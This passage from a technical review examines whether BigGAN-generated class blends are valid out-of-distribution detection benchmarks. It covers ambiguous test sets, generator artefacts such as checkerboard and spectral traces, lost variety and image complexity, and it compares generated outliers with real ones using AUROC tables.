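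The class probabilities of a single network do not contain this distinction. Let pₑ(x) and pₘ(x) be the densities of ordinary elephant and magpie images at the image x. If both classes are equally common, then

P(elephant | x) = pₑ(x) / ( pₑ(x) + pₘ(x) )

This gives 0.5 when both densities are 20 and also when both are 0.00001. In the first case x is ambiguous because it lies where the two classes overlap, and in the second it is far from both. The sum in the denominator distinguishes the two cases, and a generative model fitted to both classes estimates that sum. If the inliers are ordinary images, such a model should give an ambiguous blend a fairly high density and a new object a very low one.

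Real networks don't always follow the formula. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a single network's entropy on outliers can be high, low or anything in between, and can differ between networks trained on the same data.

### Test sets built to be ambiguous

Both groups made test sets of deliberately ambiguous images with methods related to blending. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits, mixed the latent codes of two digits and decoded the result. They drew the labels from the predictions of an ensemble of digit classifiers, removed "junk" images on which the ensemble disagreed, and balanced the rest by class and entropy. The set, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The need to remove junk suggests that mixing codes produced a fair number of failures, even for digits. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter for their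 BigGAN blends.

Mukhoti and colleagues then treated ordinary and ambiguous digits together as inliers, and pictures of clothes as outliers. The entropy of a classifier's output gave an AUROC of only 0.83, because many ambiguous digits had entropies as high as those of the clothes. Fitting a Gaussian to the same network's internal features for each class, and measuring the density at a new image's features, raised the AUROC to 0.999. This required a network designed to give unfamiliar images different features from familiar ones. With two older designs, the density gave AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.89. Their full procedure rejects an image with a low density, and labels one with a high density and a high entropy as an ambiguous inlier.

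Weiss and colleagues object that the filter for Ambiguous-MNIST relies on the same kind of uncertainty measure that the dataset is supposed to test. Their method, AmbiGuess, trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes and forces the latent codes into two clusters with a gap between them. It then decodes points from the gap into candidate images. Another part of the network, trained to tell which class a code belongs to, estimates the two class probabilities, and a test image qualifies if these differ by at most 0.25. They made 10,000 test images of digits and 10,000 of clothes.

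To check the result, they trained four kinds of classifier and measured how often the two most probable classes were exactly the intended pair. The table gives averages over the four.

| Test images | Classifier's training images | Correct class first | Correct class in first two | Intended pair in first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess digits | Ordinary and ambiguous | 53% | 98% | 95% |
| AmbiGuess digits | Ordinary only | 42% | 64% | 32% |
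| AmbiGuess clothes | Ordinary and ambiguous | 51% | 94% | 87% |
| AmbiGuess clothes | Ordinary only | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Ordinary and ambiguous | 72% | 91% | not available |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Ordinary only | 65% | 85% | not available |

The missing figures are due to the labels of Ambiguous-MNIST, 37% of which name only one class.

For blends, the most useful results are from classifiers trained only on ordinary images. They were tested on the same images of clothes as the other classifiers but picked the intended pair of classes for only 14% of them. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to the images being out-of-distribution for these classifiers as well as ambiguous. Adding similar images to the training set removes only the novelty, not the ambiguity. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has never trained on BigGAN blends, so even a perfectly ambiguous blend of a bus and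 a vending machine would be partly new to it.

Measuring the same percentage on the BigGAN blends would take little effort. A high value would be evidence against the view that blends show new objects, but a low value would be hard to interpret because new objects, failures and unfamiliar ambiguous images could all produce it.

Weiss and colleagues also looked at 300 random images from each of their sets. Most of the digits were ambiguous as intended. Some combined the shapes of an 8 and a 3, although one supposed mixture of 0 and 1 was clearly a 0. They consider realistic ambiguity impossible for most pairs of clothes, and most of the clothing images looked like one item laid over another. In one mixture of a shoe and a bag, however, the tip of the shoe and the lower corners of the bag had almost vanished, leaving a shape that resembled both. Another mixture was just an ankle boot. A single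 method can therefore produce overlays, ambiguous shapes and ordinary members of one class, and I see no reason to expect BigGAN to be more consistent when it blends elephants and magpies.

High entropy does not reliably identify ambiguous images, so someone has to look at them. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 digits with the highest entropy from the ordinary MNIST test set and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The others included invalid images and clear digits that the classifier handled badly.

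### Photographs of two known classes

An image can also contain two complete objects from known classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that screens for dangerous objects but passes a photograph of a knife and a hat because it recognises the hat. A single label is wrong for this image even though nothing in it is new.

The BROAD benchmark covers five kinds of departure from ImageNet, including generated images. One of its sets, CoComageNet, is made of photographs that each contain at least two classes. It uses 17 classes that ImageNet shares with COCO, and contains the 2,000 COCO photographs in which the second-largest of these classes fills the most space. The inliers are ImageNet photographs of the same 17 classes.

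COCO and ImageNet photographs also differ in other ways, so Guille-Escuret and colleagues made a control set of COCO photographs that contain only one of the classes. A ResNet-50 with the maximum softmax probability as the score had an AUROC of 0.675 on the two-class photographs, while every detector they tested performed near chance on the control set. The change of source therefore explains little of the margin over chance. Most of it presumably comes from the second object, though a picture with two large objects may also be more crowded.

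A similar control would suit the BigGAN benchmarks. For example, a blend of ImageNet's African and Indian elephants should still be an elephant. If a detector separated these blends from ordinary elephants about as well as it separates elephant/magpie blends from elephants and magpies, little of its score on the elephant/magpie blends would be due to their being a new kind of animal.

The next table compares maximum softmax with the feature-based Mahalanobis distance. The figures for digits and clothes are from Weiss and colleagues, who included ambiguous images in the training data. The figures for photographs are from Guille-Escuret and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50.

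| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digits | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Clothes shown to a digit classifier | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous clothes | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Digits shown to a clothes classifier | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Photographs of two known classes | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Photographs of new classes | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The Mahalanobis distance detects new content but scores ambiguous and two-class images as more familiar than ordinary ones. Maximum softmax does best on ambiguous images. The contrast depends somewhat on the network. With a vision transformer, the distance reached 0.63 on two-class photographs and 0.97 on new classes. Still, a benchmark with mostly ambiguous blends could rank these two detectors in the opposite order from one whose blends are mostly new objects. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of blend dominates can't tell which ability a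 high score reflects.

Wang and colleagues' own tests avoid part of this problem because their generative models use no class labels and produce no class probabilities. But it is still unclear whether such a model should reject a blend.

### Which side to blend

The main text and appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper differ on whether the blends are inliers or outliers, and the choice affects what the benchmark measures. Using blends as inliers is less natural, but it makes the outliers easy to describe, since each is generated from a class vector for a single class. An outlier also can't be ambiguous between known classes, because the detector has none.

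Using the blends as outliers makes the test look more like real use, but the benchmark then counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts an ambiguous blend. The resemblance is also limited, because an unknown beetle is not usually an equal mixture of two known beetles. Fitting the detector to elephants alone would remove the ambiguity between known classes, and ordinary magpies could then serve as clear outliers to compare with the blends.

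Blends that look just like one endpoint class cause trouble on either side. As inliers, they teach the detector that ordinary elephants are familiar. As outliers, they are wrongly labelled test images. Suppose that a share q of the blends look like ordinary elephants or magpies, in equal numbers, and that all the others are obviously different. A detector that responds only to the object can do no better than guess on that share, so whichever side is blended,

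AUROC ≤ (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* that some generated outliers still show inlier objects, such as a recognisable horse, because the generator has usually been trained only on inliers. This is a problem for several methods that train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on generated images so that it will do the same on real outliers. Earlier methods tried to select images without inlier objects, for instance from regions of low density or from an early stage of the generator's training, but these rules make mistakes. The objection also applies to BigGAN, because it was trained only on photographs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

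Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with a set of real outliers, then replaced some of the outliers with inlier images. As the share of these false outliers rose from 0 to 75%, the share of test outliers that the detector accepted (FPR@95) rose from 35.7% to 64.2%. The false outliers were real photographs, so the experiment measures how much they harm detection but not how often a generator produces them.

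An image can evidently be useful as a training outlier without showing a new kind of object, so the usefulness of blends in this kind of training would not show that they are novel. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, a method called CMG, which generates mixtures of classes, accepted 39.8% of test outliers, against 50.0% for the plain softmax baseline. But Zheng and colleagues' own method, ATOL, accepted only 20.8% when it used a generator with random weights, which cannot produce images of objects.

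### What people see in the blends

Wang and colleagues do not report having independent viewers label their blends, so their claim that the blends differ semantically from both classes rests on their own inspection. The ambiguous test sets have a similar weakness. Networks labelled Ambiguous-MNIST, and Weiss and colleagues judged their samples themselves, leaving an experiment with other people to future work.

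For BigGAN blends, such an experiment would be simple. Annotators would see blends mixed with ordinary generated images and say whether each one shows the first class, the second, something that could be either, parts of both, another kind of object, or nothing recognisable. They should see each image at its original 128 pixels and, in a separate session, after cropping and shrinking to 32, because the detectors only receive the small version. With 400 blends per pair of classes, the sampling error of each percentage would be at most about 5 points.

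The answers would also show the limit of how much recognising the object could explain a score. The highest AUROC on elephant/magpie is 0.93, from the smaller variational autoencoder with the likelihood ratio. By the formula above, if people took more than 14% of those blends for ordinary elephants or magpies, recognising the object could not fully explain that score.

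## Artefacts of generated images that can confound the results

Every image in the BigGAN benchmarks contains artefacts of the network that generated it. An artefact that is equally common and equally strong in inliers and outliers cannot help a detector tell them apart. But if it is more common or stronger in one group, a detector that responds to it can score well without recognising any object.

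To make this precise, suppose that an image consists of some content s and an artefact a, and that the two are independent. The best possible outlier score is the ratio of the two densities:

p_out(s, a) / p_in(s, a) = [ p_out(s) / p_in(s) ] · [ p_out(a) / p_in(a) ]

If both sides share the artefact, the last factor is 1 and only the content matters. This requires the artefact to be independent of the content. If an artefact grows stronger on vivid colours, for example, a difference in colour between the two sides also produces a difference in the artefact.

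Blends can have different artefacts from ordinary samples because the generator was not trained on their class vectors. Training pushed the generator to remove visible faults from ordinary samples, but not faults that appear only halfway between two classes. However, the same layers produce both kinds of image, so many of their artefacts should be the same.

### Checkerboards and spectral traces

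A generator builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced a common checkerboard pattern in generated images to this enlargement. Many early generators used a layer called deconvolution, in which each point of the small grid adds a weighted patch to the larger one. If the patches are three pixels wide but start two pixels apart, they overlap at every second pixel.

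Take a row of ones and let each of them add 1 to three neighbouring pixels. Away from the edges, the result is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions the overlaps multiply:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A flat area has become a checkerboard whose highest values are four times its lowest. Training can in principle find weights that cancel the pattern, but Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to remove it completely. The pattern appears even in a generator with random weights, so it comes from the architecture, not the training data.

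They also noticed that the checkerboard pattern is most prominent in unusual colours. A layer can produce the average colour from a constant alone, but bright red requires a larger contribution from the overlapping patches. With such a generator, images of red buses would show a stronger checkerboard than greyish hybrids.

Their remedy was to enlarge the grid by ordinary resizing, such as copying each pixel, and then apply a convolution. BigGAN does this. This method removes the visible checkerboard, but Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) found in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* that traces remain in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves. In photographs, the strength of the waves falls smoothly as their frequency rises. Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of four GANs trained on dog photographs,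 including BigGAN, and often found a grid-like pattern on top of this decline.

The traces can be very easy to detect. A linear classifier working on raw pixels distinguished real portraits from those generated by another GAN, StyleGAN, with 75.8% accuracy. When Frank and colleagues converted the images to frequencies, a linear classifier could separate the two sets fully.

Some arithmetic explains why resizing leaves a trace. Copying pixels turns a smooth wave into a staircase, and a staircase contains a second, faster wave. If the original wave has f cycles per pixel after enlargement, this ghost has ½ − f cycles, and its strength relative to the original is tan(πf). A wave that repeats every 10 pixels therefore has a ghost that repeats every 2.5 pixels, at 32% of its strength. Smoothing the enlarged grid with the weights 1, 2, 1 reduces the ghost to about 3%, and the wider filter 1, 4,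 6, 4, 1 reduces it to about 0.4%. Frank and colleagues trained three StyleGANs that differed in exactly this respect, and the artefacts weakened in the same order. (The learned layers that follow can strengthen or weaken a ghost, so the percentages describe only the enlargement.)

A ghost's strength is proportional to that of the wave that causes it, so detailed images have stronger ghosts than smooth ones. If BigGAN's blends are smoother than its ordinary samples, the two will have different spectral traces even though the same layers produce both.

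Some of these flaws are common to many generators. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who are not the group behind the benchmark, trained a classifier to tell photographs from the images of one GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on ten other kinds of generator. On BigGAN images, its average precision was 72.2%, where chance is 50%. This rose to 88.2% when they randomly blurred and compressed the training images, although the test images had neither treatment. Variety in the training images also mattered, as average precision was only 66.4% when they showed two kinds of object instead of 20.

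Both studies compare generated images with photographs, so they measure artefacts that blends and ordinary BigGAN samples may well share. They show that a detector can easily find these artefacts, but they do not estimate how much the artefacts differ between blends and ordinary samples.

### Which traces survive the reduction in size

Wang and colleagues shrink their cropped images by a factor of two, or three for bus/vending machine, which removes some of the finest traces. The smaller images can only represent waves whose original period was at least twice the reduction factor, which is 4 pixels for the twofold reduction and 6 for the threefold one. Shorter waves may disappear or turn into longer ones, depending on the resizing method, which Wang and colleagues do not specify.

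If each final pixel is the average of a k × k block, the checkerboard above vanishes when k is 2, because every 2 × 2 block contains 4, 2, 2 and 1 and so averages 2.25. When k is 3, the pattern remains at a third of its strength. Along a row that alternates between 2 and 1, the first block of three holds 2, 1, 2 and averages 1.67, and the next holds 1, 2, 1 and averages 1.33, so the values still alternate from one final pixel to the next.

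In general, a wave of frequency f keeps this share of its strength:

| sin(kπf) / ( k · sin(πf) ) |

BigGAN-deep doubles its grid five times, from 4 to 128 pixels, so it could leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. The table shows what happens to each pattern.

| Repeats in the generated image every | After twofold reduction | After threefold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | gone | every 2 pixels, 33% strength |
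| 4 pixels | every 2 pixels, up to 71% | every 4 pixels, 33% |
| 8 pixels | every 4 pixels, 92% | every 2.7 pixels, 80% |
| 16 pixels | every 8 pixels, 98% | every 5.3 pixels, 95% |
| 32 pixels | every 16 pixels, over 99% | every 10.7 pixels, 99% |

If the software kept every second or third pixel instead of averaging, the twofold reduction would still hide the finest pattern, but the threefold reduction would keep it at full strength. Either way, bus/vending machine is the pair most exposed to the finest pattern, and the coarser patterns survive in all three benchmarks.

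Even a faint remnant of a grid pattern could affect the white noise test. A pattern that alternates from row to row is correlated with itself at all twelve vertical distances the test uses. If it makes up a share v of the variance of the prediction errors, it adds about 3,072 × 12 × v² to the test statistic. A share of 3% adds 33, enough to stand out clearly from pure noise. The test is also affected when only the training images have the pattern, because a model fitted to images with a fixed grid predicts that grid, and its errors on an image without one contain the missing grid.

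With PixelCNN++, the white noise test had its highest AUROC, 0.76, on bus/vending machine. A leftover grid would explain this, but so would the repeating windows and shelves in buses and vending machines.

### Lost variety

A generator can also leave out some of what its training photographs show. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, measured this loss by training an image classifier only on generated images and testing it on real ones. If a generator such as BigGAN-deep reproduced the full range of each class, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on photographs.

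It did much worse. At 256 pixels, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images labelled 42.7% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, against 73.1% for the one trained on photographs. At 128 pixels, the benchmark's resolution, the figures were 40.6% and 68.8%, a loss of 28.2 percentage points. (The abstract gives the loss as 27.9%, a figure that later work repeats. According to the paper's own results, this is the relative fall in top-five accuracy at 256 pixels, from 91.5% to 65.9%, where an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the classifier's five best guesses.)

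The loss in accuracy varied widely between classes. Accuracy was 0% for balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, but for six other classes it was slightly higher than with real training images. One of the six was the African elephant, so if Wang and colleagues used that class for elephant/magpie, one of their endpoint classes is among BigGAN-deep's best.

Truncation makes the loss worse. At 256 pixels, accuracy was highest (42.7%) with a truncation value of 1.5, and fell to 32.9% at 0.8 and 25.5% at 0.6. The benchmark uses 0.7 and 0.8. These values are not exactly equivalent, because Ravuri and Vinyals redraw entries of the noise vector beyond twice the truncation value, unlike either definition given earlier. Still, the benchmark's settings probably remove a good deal of variety from both sides.

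Classifiers trained on generated images can be less accurate on photographs than those trained on real images, and lost variety is only part of the reason. In *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers for ten ImageNet classes on 13,000 BigGAN images. Accuracy on photographs was 70.6%, against 88.4% with real training images. Replacing half of the generated images with new ones after each pass through the data raised accuracy to 78.6%. Recomputing the means and variances stored in the classifier from unlabelled photographs also added 5.8 points, without retraining or adding training images. This suggests that generated images also differ from photographs in their general statistics.

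With both changes and ten times as much training, the classifier reached 88.8%. For these ten classes, much of the original problem was that a fixed set of samples covered too little of what the generator could produce. Wang and colleagues' 200,000 images per benchmark should largely avoid that problem, but more samples cannot add views of an object that the generator never produces.

In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a generator returns nearly the same image whatever its noise vector. Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023), in *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, found this in BigGAN-deep at 128 pixels by grouping 50,000 of its images by similarity. One group held 100 virtually identical images, which were all the images generated for two classes, "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". Five other classes, including rapeseed and odometer, had also collapsed.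 The original BigGAN had not collapsed on any of them. Their copy of BigGAN-deep came from a different software package than Wang and colleagues' did, so the affected classes may differ.

None of the three benchmarks includes a collapsed class, but a researcher who picked pairs automatically could easily include one. If the two keyboard classes were the outliers, the test set would contain thousands of copies of one picture. The AUROC would then be the share of inliers that score lower than that picture, and its confidence interval would look very narrow even though it was based on a single outlier image.

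Milder differences in variety can also change likelihood scores, even when the inliers and outliers show exactly the same kinds of object. Suppose a model has learned 100 independent features of the inliers, each normally distributed with variance 1. If the outliers have the same means but a variance of 1.1, the one-sided likelihood test has an AUROC of 0.68. If their variance is 0.9, the AUROC is 0.30, because the outliers cluster more tightly than the inliers around the point of highest density.

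The direction of this effect in the benchmarks is hard to predict. Ordinary samples should be more varied than blends of one kind because they come from two classes. But a blend's class embedding is usually shorter than an ordinary one, which gives the noise vector relatively more influence on the image and could make blends more varied.

Blends may also have lower image quality than samples from their endpoint classes. *Instance Selection for GANs* (DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor, 2020) compared 700 photographs with 700 BigGAN images for each ImageNet class. BigGAN did better on classes whose photographs lie closer together in a classifier's feature space. DeVries and colleagues suspect that GANs perform worse wherever examples are sparse. A half-and-half blend has no training photographs, so by the same reasoning its quality should be lower, though they did not test blends.

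### When only one side is generated

The BROAD benchmark, introduced earlier for its photographs of two known classes, also shows how strongly a generator can affect scores when generated images are compared with photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues generated 25 BigGAN images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and treated them as outliers, with real ImageNet photographs as inliers. The outliers show the same kinds of object as the inliers because the aim was to detect synthetic images.

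A ResNet-50 classifier labelled 88.6% of the BigGAN images correctly but only 74.2% of the photographs, apparently because BigGAN tends to generate typical, easily recognised examples. Of the 17 individual detectors, 12 therefore had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate BigGAN images as more normal than real ones. The AUROC was 0.414 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.325 for ViM, which combines the network's class scores with its internal features.

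GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients an image produces in the network, was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.757. The generated images therefore differ measurably from photographs, but most detectors score them as more in-distribution than the photographs.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues made a second set of synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, using the prompt "High quality image of a" followed by a class name. The ResNet-50 recognised only 47.4% of these images, and nearly all detectors rated them as less normal than photographs. The main results average the two sets, which hides the difference between them.

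| Detector (ResNet-50) | BigGAN images | Stable Diffusion images | Average of the two | Photographs of new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.414 | 0.698 | 0.556 | 0.673 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.390 | 0.719 | 0.554 | 0.723 |
| ViM | 0.325 | 0.741 | 0.533 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm | 0.757 | 0.555 | 0.656 | 0.755 |

Maximum softmax responds clearly to both sets of synthetic images, but in opposite directions, so its average of 0.556 makes it look like a weak detector. All 17 detectors average above 0.5, even though 12 of them rank BigGAN images the wrong way round.

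The reversal depends partly on the classifier. A vision transformer recognised BigGAN images only slightly better than photographs (86.3% against 85.3%), and its maximum softmax had an AUROC of 0.548. GradNorm again did well, with an AUROC of 0.738.

A test for new kinds of object can mislead if only the outliers are generated. With a ResNet-50, GradNorm has almost the same AUROC on BigGAN images of familiar classes (0.757) as on photographs of new ones (0.755), so a good score on generated outliers would not be evidence that it had detected a new kind of object. ViM would have the opposite problem, because the typical look of BigGAN images would make it score even new objects as familiar. ViM's AUROC is 0.06 higher than GradNorm's on photographs of new classes but 0.43 lower on the BigGAN images, so a comparison on generated outliers could rank the two detectors in the wrong order.

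Wang and colleagues avoid this error by generating both the ordinary images and the blends. But the BROAD results show that a generator can change how typical an image looks without changing the object. If BigGAN produces clear, typical images of ordinary classes and vaguer images of blends, their design still has a milder version of the same problem.

### Image complexity

The bus/vending machine pair provides the best evidence of such a difference. The likelihood ratio failed on this pair with PixelCNN++, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the outliers being slightly more complex than the inliers, as measured by compressed size.

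An invented example shows how the ratio can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose a model needs 3.0 bits per dimension for a typical inlier and 3.1 for a typical outlier, while the compressor needs 4.0 and 4.2. The plain likelihood correctly gives the outlier the higher score. The ratio subtracts the compressed size, which gives −1.0 for the inlier and −1.1 for the outlier, so the inlier scores higher.

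The same explanation raises doubts about the plain likelihood's success on this pair. More complex images generally get lower likelihoods, so outliers need to be only slightly more complex to raise the one-sided test's AUROC above 0.5. Correcting for complexity lowered the AUROC with all three deep models. Complexity probably accounts for a good part of the original scores, but the correction is too crude to show how much.

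The outliers are more complex than the blends, which suggests that blending loses some detail. Differences between the objects, such as a bus having more parts than a balloon, would not explain this alone. If BigGAN generated blends with a level of detail halfway between their two classes, blends and outliers would have the same average complexity. This reasoning assumes that the blends are the inliers, as in the main text, and that nothing else moves the average away from halfway.

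On elephant/magpie, the ratio improved the results of both autoencoders, but the outliers are not necessarily simpler. Subtracting the compressed size removes some of the variation in complexity within the inliers and within the outliers, which can make any remaining difference between the two groups easier to detect. Wang and colleagues plotted the distributions only for bus/vending machine and do not report how well file size alone would separate any of the pairs.

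### Checks for differential artefacts

Researchers could test for these problems with fairly little work. The following checks are proposals based on the arguments above, and Wang and colleagues did not carry them out.

The simplest check for differences in image complexity is to report the AUROC of file size alone for each pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets. If it is far from 0.5, the researcher can sort the test images into groups of nearly equal file size and compute each detector's AUROC within the groups. With 40,000 test images, 20 groups would hold about 2,000 images each. A detector whose AUROC drops to 0.5 within the groups was probably responding to complexity.

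A classifier trained only on artefacts would show whether blends carry a trace of their own. The researcher would generate blends and ordinary samples from, say, 50 pairs of classes that include neither elephants nor magpies, crop and shrink them as in the benchmark, and keep only the high-frequency part of each spectrum. The researcher would then train a linear classifier to tell blends from ordinary samples and test it on the elephant/magpie images. A high AUROC would mean that blends in general are recognisable without their objects. To find out whether a detector uses this trace, the researcher could check whether the detector's scores correlate with the classifier's output among blends alone or among ordinary samples alone.

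A more targeted test uses a class vector with 0.71 for one class, such as elephant, and 0 for all others. The resulting embedding is about as short as that of a typical blend, but no second class is mixed in. The image should still show an elephant, although the generator never received such an input in training. If a detector separates these elephants from ordinary ones, it is responding to the unusual input. A weaker class signal could also distort the animal, so people should confirm that the images still look like elephants.

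The sweep of the mixing weight λ described earlier would be more informative if the researcher also recorded how often people still name the original class. Suppose nearly everyone still sees an elephant at λ = 0.2, but a detector already separates these images from ordinary elephant images with an AUROC of 0.7. Most of that score must then come from something other than a new kind of object.

If both the inliers and the outliers were blends, any general trace of blending would appear in both sets. The inliers could remain half bus and half vending machine, while the outliers would blend another pair with similar backgrounds, such as trolleybus and refrigerator. A detector that works by distinguishing blended from ordinary images should then lose much of its advantage. Because the objects would also differ from those in the original test, this check needs several control pairs.

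Blurring or recompressing the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the same way, then refitting the detectors, would test how much the detectors rely on fine detail. This should ideally happen at 128 pixels, before the images are shrunk. A large drop in AUROC would suggest that the detectors relied on fine traces of the generator, provided that people can still recognise the objects as well as before. A stable AUROC would be weaker evidence that artefacts don't matter, because patterns that repeat every 16 or 32 pixels survive a mild blur, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a suitably trained classifier can still detect generated images after blurring and compression.

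Finally, a researcher could repeat the benchmark with a second generator. The original BigGAN is the easiest choice and lacks the collapsed classes that Assogba and colleagues found, but it probably shares many artefacts with BigGAN-deep. A generator that is not a GAN would be more independent. Ravuri and Vinyals tested one, a hierarchical autoregressive model, at 128 pixels. A classifier trained on its images reached 54.1% accuracy on photographs, against 40.6% for one trained on BigGAN-deep images. The autoregressive model also takes a class label, but they did not try to blend classes with it, so the researcher would first have to check whether its blends show anything recognisable.

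## Other generated benchmarks and whether their rankings hold for real images

People use benchmarks mainly to choose between detectors, so a generated benchmark would still be useful if generator artefacts changed every score but left the detectors in the same order as on photographs. But in Wang and colleagues' results, the best test on the CIFAR photographs was not the best on the BigGAN images, averaged over the three class pairs, for any of their three deep models. With PixelCNN++, the likelihood ratio ranked first on photographs and tied for last on generated images. With both autoencoders, the white noise test ranked first on photographs and third on generated images. However, this compares only four tests, and some of the averages differ by less than 0.01.

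Other researchers have since generated outliers in different ways, and three groups also tested the same detectors on real outliers.

### A generator trained to make classifiers disagree

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a GAN specifically to produce outliers. (Mukhoti also led the work on Ambiguous-MNIST.) They wanted near-OOD images, which they define as images that look like the inliers but differ from them in meaning. For CIFAR and ImageNet they used the BigGAN architecture. The discriminator trains as usual, while the generator minimises a loss with three terms:

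loss = E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ] + λₚ · E[ d(x, G(z)) ] − λₛ · E[ I(G(z)) ]

The first term is the ordinary generator loss. In the second, d is a perceptual distance between a photograph x and a generated image, so minimising it keeps the output visually close to the inliers. In the third, I is the disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers trained on the inlier classes, and the minus sign means that training increases it.

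The distance d compares the two images inside VGG, a network trained to classify photographs:

d(x, y) = Σ ‖fₗ(x) − fₗ(y)‖² / (HₗWₗ), summed over layers l

Here fₗ(x) holds the activations in layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's grid. The formula does not match each generated image with a particular photograph, which has a side effect. If g stands for the activations of one generated image, then

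average of ‖f(x) − g‖² = spread of f(x) around its mean + ‖mean of f(x) − g‖²

Only the last part depends on the generated image, and it is smallest when g equals the average over the photographs. The term therefore pulls generated images towards an average appearance and may make them less varied than the inliers.

The disagreement I is the entropy difference defined earlier for ensembles. It should be high for a new kind of object, because nothing leads separately trained networks to predict the same wrong class.

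Mukhoti and colleagues set λₚ to 1 and tried values of λₛ from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They pooled the images from all the resulting generators and kept those on which an ensemble's disagreement fell within a fixed band. For ImageNet, the band is 0.4 to 0.8 and the ensemble has three fairly small networks. With natural logarithms, the disagreement among three networks is at most ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows how the filter treats some simple cases.

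| Predictions of the three networks | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All certain of the same class | 0 | Discarded |
| All split evenly between the same two classes | 0 | Discarded |
| All spread evenly over all 1,000 classes | 0 | Discarded |
| Two certain of one class, the third of another | 0.64 | Kept |
| Each certain of a different class | 1.10 | Discarded |

The lower limit removes ambiguous images, whereas nothing filters them out of the BigGAN blends. But it also removes images for which all three networks spread their predictions evenly, which is the ideal response to an unknown object. The remaining images are therefore skewed towards those that classifiers handle badly, which accounts for some of the benchmark's difficulty.

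### Results on ImageNet

The strongest model in the 2022 version was ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer that reads an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It had an AUROC of 0.914 on ImageNet-O and 0.847 on the generated images, using the entropy of its predictions as the outlier score. ImageNet-O contains photographs of classes outside the standard 1,000, selected because they fooled a ResNet-50. Mukhoti and colleagues added two convolutional networks and three more sets of real outliers in the version published in 2023. The table gives that version's AUROCs for entropy.

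| Model | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 0.924 | 0.662 | 0.940 | 0.967 | 0.847 |
| ViT-L-32 | 0.895 | 0.602 | 0.910 | 0.942 | 0.817 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.892 | 0.632 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.806 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.789 | 0.565 | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.770 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.570 | 0.543 | 0.618 | 0.661 | 0.576 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.542 |

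Of the 16 AUROCs that appear in both versions, eight differ noticeably, seven of them by a whole number of percentage points. These differences look more like the result of copying errors than of retraining. The entropy results on the generated images are the same in both versions.

Mukhoti and colleagues report that every detector does worse on their images than on the standard sets other than Species. This is true for the transformers, but for the two convolutional networks, 5 of the 12 AUROCs are slightly higher on the generated images than on ImageNet-O. This is unsurprising given how ImageNet-O's makers chose its photographs.

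### How much the agreement in rank proves

Mukhoti and colleagues found that models rank in a similar order on real and generated outliers. They conclude from this that researchers may not need a separate outlier dataset, and could instead train the generator on the inliers and rank detectors on its output.

The generated set and the four real-image outlier sets rank the six models similarly. Of the 15 pairs the models form, the generated set orders all 15 the same way as ImageNet-O, 14 the same way as Species and Textures, and 13 the same way as OpenImage-O, which puts ViT-B-16 first. Eight of the pairs compare a transformer with a much weaker convolutional network, so almost any outlier set would order them the same way. The sets agree even more closely on detection methods, with all five ranking them in exactly the same order within each of the six models.

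That perfect agreement is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound, because Species gives the same order of methods as the other sets even though more than half of its images contain a familiar object. The methods are also closely related. All of them compute a score from the classifier's outputs, except the Mahalanobis distance, which Mukhoti and colleagues ran only on the convolutional networks. A harder test would include detectors that work in different ways and that real benchmarks rank differently.

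An engineer also can't tell from a ranking how well a detector will work. The ViT-L-16 detector scores from 0.662 to 0.967 on the real sets, and an engineer who had only its 0.847 on generated images wouldn't know which figure to expect. The method would be most useful in a new domain such as medical scans, but there may be no real outliers there with which to check even the ranking.

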